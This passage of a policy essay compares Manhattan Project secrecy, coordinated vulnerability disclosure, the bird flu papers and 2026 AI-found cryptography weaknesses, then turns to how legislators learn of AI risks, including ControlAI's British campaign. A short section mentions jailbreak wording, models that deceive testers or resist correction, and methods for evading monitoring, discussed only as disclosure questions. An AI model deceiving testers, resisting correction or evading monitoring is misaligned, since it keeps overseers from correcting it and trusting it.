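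Secrecy may have kept sceptical politicians from cancelling a good bet, but officials would eventually have to explain the spending. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. Nobody knows how much it influenced the decision, but an earlier debate about the spending would have reduced the pressure to show results.

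### Leaks, spies and unchecked calculations

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In one case, several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

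Ord estimates that the project took about 220,000 person-years of work, or roughly one leak per 150 person-years. That is nearly 30 times the highest rate in Grimes's study of conspiracies. The public still didn't find out, because most of those who talked knew only a fragment and the press was under wartime censorship. Grimes's model treats any leak as the end of the secret, which is evidently too simple for a project divided into compartments.

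Most of the 1,500 cases involved careless talk. The spies who did serious damage had legitimate access and usually acted out of conviction. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on physicists than money did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Moscow detailed designs for the plutonium bomb. The Soviets may have received 10,000 pages in total, and historians often estimate that this saved them a year or two. They tested their first bomb in 1949. So Kokotajlo was right that the project kept its secrets from Congress better than from the Soviet Union.

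Secrecy also limited who could check for mistakes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. His colleagues did new calculations that convinced them and Teller that this was impossible. They were right, but no outside scientist reviewed the work, and the people doing it badly wanted the bomb to be feasible. This matters because experts can miss errors in their own work. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of five million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

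### The scientists who objected

After Roosevelt learned of the MAUD report, he restricted decisions about nuclear policy to a small committee. Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Some did so anyway, but they could appeal only to the few officials who already knew about the bomb.

Bohr feared an arms race after the war and in 1944 proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, as a step towards joint control. He persuaded Roosevelt, by Ord's account, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright. Moscow already had the secret Churchill was protecting, so in hindsight the offer would have given away little, though nobody can tell whether Stalin would have responded.

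In June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, because using it on a city would set a dangerous precedent and weaken the case for international control, according to CERN Courier. The Franck Report was classified, so the scientists could not take their argument to Congress or the newspapers. That month, a panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one.

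On July 17 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had refused them. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories, according to Ord. Szilard had done more than anyone to persuade physicists to keep their research secret, and six years later the same secrecy prevented him from reaching the public.

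A wider hearing might not have changed the decision to use the bomb. Truman's advisers expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more people than the bomb would. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Teller, for example, suggested that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and so make peace more likely. But whether to use it was mostly a question of ethics and foreign policy. Physicists and generals had no special authority on such questions, and secrecy kept nearly everyone else out of the discussion.

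### The Smyth Report

Groves knew that scientists would talk once they went home after the war. He therefore commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write a public history of the project, known as the Smyth Report. The government released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained in general terms how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion, the difficult method of detonating a plutonium bomb. Scientists now knew what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further.

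The Smyth Report gave Americans a basis for debating nuclear policy. The Soviets learned less from it than they might have, because they already had much of the information from spies and used the report mainly to confirm it. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

Groves's censors accidentally showed Soviet readers that reactor poisoning was an important problem. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned this effect, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The censors removed the sentence from the second printing, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two versions line by line.

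Physicists and officials had mostly expected the secrecy to end soon after the war. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". He argued that the United States could not keep scientific knowledge from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists. He did not propose sharing manufacturing details. Scientists who had worked on the project said more bluntly that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

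In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a special category of secret nuclear information called "restricted data". Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* traces this system back to the scientists' own wartime censorship, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. Wellerstein told Grace that control had passed gradually from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. Plans for international control collapsed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and measures that their designers had thought temporary became permanent.

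### Oppenheimer's panel and Eisenhower

In April 1952 the State Department asked five advisers, including Oppenheimer as chairman and Bush, to study disarmament. They reported in January 1953, just as Dwight Eisenhower became president. They feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy each other, however many more bombs the Americans built. Voters and most officials could not think sensibly about this because they didn't know how fast the stockpiles were growing. The panel's first recommendation was that the government be candid with the American people about the arms race.

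Oppenheimer made the argument publicly in *Foreign Affairs* that July, comparing the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He had to describe the race without the figures that would have proved his point, because they were still secret.

Eisenhower was sympathetic, and his staff began drafting a frank speech under the name Operation Candor. Early drafts described the destruction of American cities so vividly that they seemed likely to frighten people without offering any hope. Eisenhower had doubts about how much to explain. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary in May 1953 that the president had suggested keeping the public confused about the difference between fission and fusion, the process that powers a hydrogen bomb.

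The result was the "Atoms for Peace" speech, which Eisenhower gave at the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He revealed that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He did not say how many bombs the country had. Most of the attention went to his proposal that countries contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful uses. That proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

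Eisenhower followed the panel's advice to tell the public about the danger, but he did not disclose the numbers, which voters would have needed to judge whether the country was building too many bombs. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Fuller disclosure might not have slowed this, since many Americans would have wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Within weeks of the speech, Oppenheimer lost his access to nuclear secrets after someone accused him of being a Soviet agent, and he could no longer advise on the policy from inside the government.

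### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI writers often compare themselves with the atomic scientists. For example, *IV. The Project* in Situational Awareness likens early alarm about human-level AI to Szilard's early alarm about the bomb in arguing for a government AI project. The comparison is flattering in hindsight, but Wellerstein describes Szilard as half crank and half visionary, and people in 1934 had no good way to tell whether his warning was right. Today's warnings are more like those of 1939, when experiments had shown that the danger was plausible and experts still disagreed about how close it was.

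The war made secrecy much easier to maintain. American physicists accepted censorship as France was falling, and according to the Manhattan Project's official history, its employees kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. An AI company can offer its staff money and a mission, but their friends may work for a competitor down the road. Ord suggests that belief in open technology could motivate leaks today, as communism did then. The war also gave secrecy a natural end date, which fits Kantrowitz's view of it as a short-term weapon, but the government kept it in place after the war.

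By late 1942 the US government controlled the American bomb programme, its money and its secrets. It could order a graphite manufacturer to put the project ahead of every other customer, and it could prosecute people who talked. Several private companies control AI development, and any one of them can publish a result or release a model that the others would have held back. This is closer to the situation in 1939, when Szilard needed every laboratory to consent to secrecy and failed to persuade Joliot. But there are few frontier AI developers, and governments could regulate them all, whereas Szilard could only ask laboratories to cooperate.

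Physical materials were the other major constraint on the bomb. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviets had detailed designs by 1945 but still needed four more years to build a bomb. In a report on historical models for AI governance, RAND distinguishes between governing physical and non-physical assets, and finds that none of the models is a perfect match. Training a frontier model also takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But the finished model is a file, and a thief who copied it could run it without repeating the training. A single theft could therefore do more damage than Fuchs did, which strengthens the case for guarding model weights even if capabilities and risks are public.

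Ord warns against using the nuclear history as a direct guide to AI, since AI is not primarily a weapon and the world is not in a total war. But key ideas leaked even from Los Alamos within about two months to two years, so he concludes that an AI developer can't count on a long secret lead in which to solve safety at the end, and has to do safety research alongside the rest of its work.

*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* uses the nuclear case to argue against pausing AI. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, several countries would have built the bomb at once, several years later, and that a pause in AI might likewise let competitors catch up. This is possible, but the Soviet programme took many of its designs from the American one and expanded when Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. With no American project to copy, the Soviet programme might have taken much longer.

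## Can a danger be announced while its details are withheld?

In the Smyth Report, the US government told the public roughly how its scientists had built an atomic bomb but left out how to detonate one made of plutonium. Computer security researchers routinely divide information in a similar way through coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed delay. In July 2026 the US National Security Agency and other agencies published guidance on setting up coordinated disclosure programmes.

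Coordinated disclosure normally has four steps:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the maker of the product, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which neither will publish.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix, and brings in other companies if their products have the same flaw.
4. The maker releases the fix. The finder publishes the details then, or a few weeks later when more users have installed it.

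Releasing a software fix reveals part of what was withheld. Attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, much as Soviet readers compared two printings of the Smyth Report, and can then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant a false address in a DNS server, so that people who typed in their bank's name would reach the attacker's copy of the site. The flaw was in the design of the system, so most DNS software had it. A company that fixed its product first would have shown attackers how to exploit everyone else's.

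Kaminsky told a few people he trusted, and on March 31 sixteen engineers met privately at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed that all the main vendors would release patches on the same day, July 8. They also chose a fix that protects against many ways of forging DNS replies, so the patch didn't reveal which one Kaminsky had found. Before the patch, a DNS server labelled each question it sent with one of 65,536 numbers and accepted the first reply with the right number. After the patch, it also sent each question from an unpredictable port (a numbered channel), so a forger had to guess both numbers, with up to about four billion combinations.

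Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference in August and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. Some doubted that he had found anything new. He privately briefed two of the sceptics, including Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security, and they then vouched for him. On July 21 Thomas Dullien, a German researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano then posted an explanation by mistake. It soon took the page down, but copies had spread, and working attack code appeared within days.

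The vendors kept the flaw secret for 14 weeks before the announcement, but the details came out 13 days after it. Once skilled people knew that a flaw existed and roughly where to look, one of them guessed what it was. Kaminsky had also needed to share the details with sceptics to convince them, and a firm where one of them worked then confirmed the guess. The embargo still helped because patches were available before the attack code, although many operators had not yet installed them.

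### Why set a deadline?

A vendor may be in no hurry to end an embargo, because its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack and can't complain about a flaw they haven't heard of. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore gives the vendor 90 days and then publishes the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. When the team started in 2014, some vendors took more than six months to fix a flaw. By early 2020, vendors were meeting the deadline for about 98% of the flaws it reported.

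A fixed deadline can also hurt users. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that Google's rigidity would hurt customers. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix nearly ready. Since 2021 the team has also waited 30 days after a prompt fix before publishing details, so that users have time to install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw to a vendor, it announces which product is affected and when the 90 days run out, but gives no technical details.

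The right length for an embargo depends on how long a fix takes and how soon someone else will find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the yearly figure at 15% to 20%. At those rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1% to 5%, which seems a reasonable risk to accept for a tested fix.

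Both estimates predate AI systems that search for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and public bodies its models to find them. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the project found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Attackers with similar models can find many of the same flaws, which is a reason for shorter deadlines. But maintainers also have more to fix. A volunteer project that receives 300 reports at once and can fix two a day would need 150 days to fix them all, well beyond Project Zero's limit.

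The PHP2Shell case in October 2026 showed how little time defenders may have once word of a flaw gets out. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked before the fixes were out. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Most sites seem to have escaped serious harm because the fixes were nearly ready when word leaked.

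### The bird flu papers

Biologists tried something similar in 2011, though they had no fix to wait for. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

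In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. The government would set up a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them.

The US government could not find a workable way to release the details only to people who needed them. Those people included health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, many of whom worked in the Asian countries where people were catching H5N1. Vaccine researchers also had reason to see the details. Someone would have had to decide which of these people to trust, in countries with their own laws and their own views on who should decide. A limited release also raised legal problems. American freedom-of-information law might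 have forced the government to hand over papers it held, and export rules that exempted published science did not clearly exempt papers sent privately. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board looked at revised versions at the end of March and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The new versions made clearer that most of the ferrets infected through the air had survived. Members also cited the papers' benefit for surveillance and the lack of a practical way to share them selectively. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. Both papers appeared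 in full within three months.

The board may have been wrong to reverse itself, but its original plan depended on a list of approved readers that nobody could draw up. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference before the board saw the paper, so the public already knew that the experiment was possible, which was perhaps the most useful thing an imitator could learn.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

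AI companies faced their own version of the problem in 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of the internet relies on methods that a large quantum computer could break, though nobody has yet built one large enough. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should resist such machines, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised three standards for it in 2024.

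In the first case, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found a faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still considering. HAWK's designers learned of it in June, according to QNu Labs' *Are You Ready to Witness the Future of Data Security?*. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published all the details on July 28, including code that ran the attack, and ITWeb reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day. The case was simple because no deployed system used HAWK, so nobody needed time to install a fix.

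In November, Anthropic had four papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. One described a way for a quantum computer to attack that mathematics. The company shared the work with several outside cryptographers on November 16, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and published it on November 30. The attack beats older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the reviewers, said even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the standards.

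Rumours spread during those two weeks. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the labs were almost certainly withholding discoveries of this kind. The next day *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. By the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used standard that the papers didn't address.

Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been told about the research, posted a hash of the main paper's title on November 29. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The calculation can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a title, calculate its hash and check whether it matches the posted one. Someone had recovered the title by early the next morning.

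The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the delay a "failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'" that had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the "breathless commentary" and wished people had waited for the papers. Glazer was right that there was nothing to patch, but Anthropic needed outsiders to confirm this. The private review also let more than 20 cryptographers publish a calm assessment on the same day as the papers. Anthropic might have prevented some of the panic by announcing at the start that a review was under way, what kind of cryptography it concerned, and when it would end.

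The reviewers also asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had spent. A failed attack gives people some reason to keep trusting a system, and publishing it carries little risk.

### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers, the US government warned of a more serious danger. The NSA told those who run the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that discoveries AI companies had disclosed to the government were a "significant threat". The NSA and two other US bodies also said publicly that AI discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate, widespread threat. None of the three said what the discoveries were or which cryptographic methods they affected.

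On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

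VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the private talks began in the summer and that Google had also reported progress, though less. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with their public reassurance, since an attack that only a government or a very large company can afford does not immediately threaten most people. Such an attack is much more worrying for anyone whose secrets a foreign government wants.

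The only outside check came from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whom the US had briefed. He said that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, and he too saw no immediate danger. His confirmation carries some weight because the NCSC doesn't sell AI models, but the agency is not fully independent because Britain and the United States share intelligence so closely.

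Investors reacted before they knew what the findings were. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures, one of the older methods that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace, but nobody had said publicly whether the findings applied to those signatures.

### What the clues gave away

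Cryptographers immediately searched the NSA's advice for hints. Several, including Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda, pointed to an elliptic curve called P-256, which the NSA had dropped from its recommendations in 2015. On December 4 Google announced that from March 15 its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on sites that depend on P-256 for the certificates that prove their identity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it was moving away from the curve too, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

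Mozilla said it had no inside information. Google's position is less clear because, according to VandeHei, the company had told the government about its own progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Neither company said that P-256 was broken, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that either thought it was.

Reassurances also narrow the search. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards, and the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Each denial was useful to the public, but together they directed researchers, and presumably attackers, towards whatever had not been ruled out. Knowing where to look is much less useful than having a method, but it may still greatly help someone with a powerful model, because two companies had already found weaknesses separately.

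People could also learn from how fast the insiders moved. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). After the NSA's warning, the chief executive of the NCSC told British organisations to keep to its existing timetable and finish the most urgent work by January 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic, who knew the details, brought their moves forward to the first half of 2027. Both have unusually valuable files to protect and relatively new systems, so they might have hurried anyway. But a bank planning for 2031 could reasonably wonder whether they hurried because of what they knew.

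The timetable matters because the chance of rediscovery grows over time. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw would have about a 21% chance of coming out within four years. If someone else had a 10% chance of finding it each month, an invented but not absurd figure for AI-assisted research, the chance of rediscovery would be 27% within three months and over 99% within four years.

Much of the fix was already in place. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025, most human web traffic through the company, which carries data for millions of sites, used post-quantum encryption to protect the contents of connections. Certificates were much further behind, and a little more than half of those issued in November 2026 contained a P-256 key. No update can protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper recorded years ago and kept, hoping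 to read them later.

*When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* compares this with an asteroid scare. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 2.8%, and a week later, with better data, at 0.001%. The agency could publish its reasoning each time, which cryptographers often cannot do. Eurasia Review therefore proposes that independent groups issue short, dated assessments of what they know, what must stay confidential and what anyone needs to do. The December statements came fairly close to this, except that their writers either had made the discoveries or were managing them for the government.

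### Did the companies pause?

On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. VandeHei confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear behind the request was that China might steal the work.

Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a statement that did not mention a pause. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. An AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), concluded that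 the companies appeared to be continuing their tests.

Both accounts could be true. A company might stop trying to turn a known weakness into a working attack but keep testing each new model on a routine set of problems. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they chose their words after consulting the government, and outsiders cannot tell from those words how much research stopped.

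VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption findings. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the June order on AI testing lets developers volunteer a model for up to 30 days of early government access and rules out compulsory licensing. If officials are in practice turning models down, the actual policy is stricter than the announced one. That would fail Dennis Thompson's test for acceptable secrecy, because citizens would not know the real policy.

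Press reports also described a plan to give security clearances to the researchers who continue this work and to let the NSA review their findings first. The practical case for this is that the NSA has more codebreaking expertise than any other part of the government and can warn military networks before anyone else hears of a flaw.

Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. The technologist Christopher Soghoian also objected to the plan. The NSA's two jobs conflict here, because a weakness it should help Americans fix is also one it could use against foreign targets. If the agency sees every finding first, it can delay the fix and keep the weakness for its own use.

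The NSA's history gives grounds for this worry. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. Secret keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who could predict the numbers could read the messages. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) reports that in 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 for an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, to stop NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA to alter standards. The amendment did not become law. Massie now thinks AI will inevitably find any remaining back doors.

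### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The idea of a first review by the NSA is nearly 50 years old. In the 1970s, academics began inventing their own strong cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms-export law. MIT temporarily stopped mailing out copies of the paper that introduced RSA. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent. It withdrew the order after protests.

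The two sides then compromised. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, so that the agency could ask for changes. Davida, who was a member, dissented. Some researchers took part, but open research in the field kept growing and the arrangement gradually lapsed.

In 1993 the US government wanted telephones to use the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let officials obtain a spare key. The chip's cipher was classified, so the government cleared five outside experts to examine it, and they reported no serious weakness. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype and found a way for users to disable the spare-key system. This flaw was outside the cipher, which was the part the experts had been asked to review.

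The government also treated strong encryption as a weapon and mostly limited the encryption that companies could sell abroad to 40-bit keys. In 1997 a student broke such a key in three and a half hours. The government largely dropped these limits in 2000, but the weakened methods stayed in much software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many modern browsers and websites use them.

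Officials used these controls to slow the spread of strong cryptography, which is not the aim of the 2026 requests. The NSA now wants everyone to adopt strong cryptography and is trying to contain knowledge of attacks on the older kind. That makes the current case for secrecy considerably stronger, and the secrecy should become easier to end as people adopt the new standards.

Rediscovery is a weaker part of the case. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, secretly devised what became RSA in 1973, four years before academics published it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within what they call "recent months". They may not have found exactly the same weaknesses, but a government that relied on a four-year lead today would be taking a large risk.

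### Which AI risks suit this method?

Announcing a danger while withholding the details works best when a fix exists, few people have to act, and nobody else is likely to discover them soon. The cases differ considerably on these points.

| Case | Was there a fix? | Who had to act? | What happened to the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Yes, on the day of the announcement | A few vendors, then everyone who ran a DNS server | An outsider nearly guessed it in 13 days |
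| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | No | Health officials and laboratories in many countries | The journals published it |
| HAWK, 2026 | None needed | The designers | Anthropic published it after some weeks |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Nearly ready | PHP's maintainers, then millions of websites | Word leaked before the fix |
| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | Yes, but slow to install | Almost every organisation online | Outsiders guessed at the algorithm, and the method is still secret |

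An embargo is harder to keep when more people have to act, because a fix takes longer to reach everyone and, as in the unilateralist's curse, any one person who knows the details can end the embargo by disclosing them.

Some AI problems fit the method well. If a researcher finds wording that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, the developer can usually change the system for all its users at once, and the researcher can publish afterwards. The same wording may work on other companies' models, so those companies need a warning too, as the DNS vendors did. But nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and publishing the wording would leave those copies exposed for good.

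A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen resembles the bird flu case. The developer can restrict the model, but if the knowledge gets out, the remedies are vaccines and better surveillance, which take years. The developer can reasonably announce the danger and show the evidence to a few biosecurity specialists. It will then have the same problem choosing them that the advisory board had, so it would do better to draw up a list in advance.

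A discovery that makes AI systems much more capable has no fix. If a developer announces it, rivals learn that there is something to look for, and the DNS case suggests that skilled people may need only days to find it. Keeping it entirely secret leaves officials unable to prepare. The developer could announce what its new system can do without saying what made the improvement possible, though competitors will study the announcement as closely as cryptographers studied the NSA's advice.

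Developers don't yet know how to reliably remove a model's tendency to deceive its testers or resist correction, so if they withhold evidence of it until they have a fix, they might never release it. Most attackers have little use for the details, but outside researchers need them to look for a fix. A developer may still have to withhold some material, such as a method for evading its monitoring system, until it has closed that gap. It has much less reason to withhold what the model did, how often it did it and how the developer found out.

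## What do governments learn when AI risks are not made public?

When a developer tells the government about a danger but not the public, only a few officials may know, and they may not be free to tell anyone else. During the Manhattan Project, for example, officials hid the purpose of its spending from nearly all of Congress. A regulator who hears about an AI incident in confidence can't easily use it to persuade legislators to change the law.

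Legislators also miss information that is already public. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, quotes an American advocate who visited congressional offices in December 2024 and found that people in at least five were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, the advocate met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works. British legislators have small teams, often of two to five people, and have to follow every subject that comes before Parliament.

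Governments learn about AI risks mainly from companies that brief officials privately, government institutes that test models, and campaigners who explain the risks to legislators. A company can reveal secrets in a briefing, but it chooses which ones. An institute can observe a model's behaviour directly if the company gives it access. Campaigners seldom know any secrets, but they reach ordinary legislators, whom companies and institutes may not brief.

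### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, it began asking British legislators for meetings. The meetings were private, but ControlAI asked each legislator to sign a public statement. García Martínez, who leads the work, says the aim is to create common knowledge, since legislators can see from a signature that a colleague takes the problem seriously.

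The statement notes that AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though MPs and staff who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it.

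By May 5, 2026, 125 legislators had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Westminster accounted for 93 of them, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did this work, holding more than 160 meetings. Of the legislators who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed.

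Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, so the campaign could not expect half of all legislators to sign. Meetings also can't explain every signature. Even if all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted legislators, a 48.5% signing rate would give about 78 signatures, so dozens of others probably signed by email or before they met anyone.

García Martínez's account of how support spread resembles Granovetter's threshold model. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily through one briefing after another. After that, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and legislators found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. At the same time, more constituents were writing to their MPs, and sexualised deepfakes had made the harms of AI more visible.

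The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | Support gained | Time taken | Staff working on politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate bill) | 246 legislators | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
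| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
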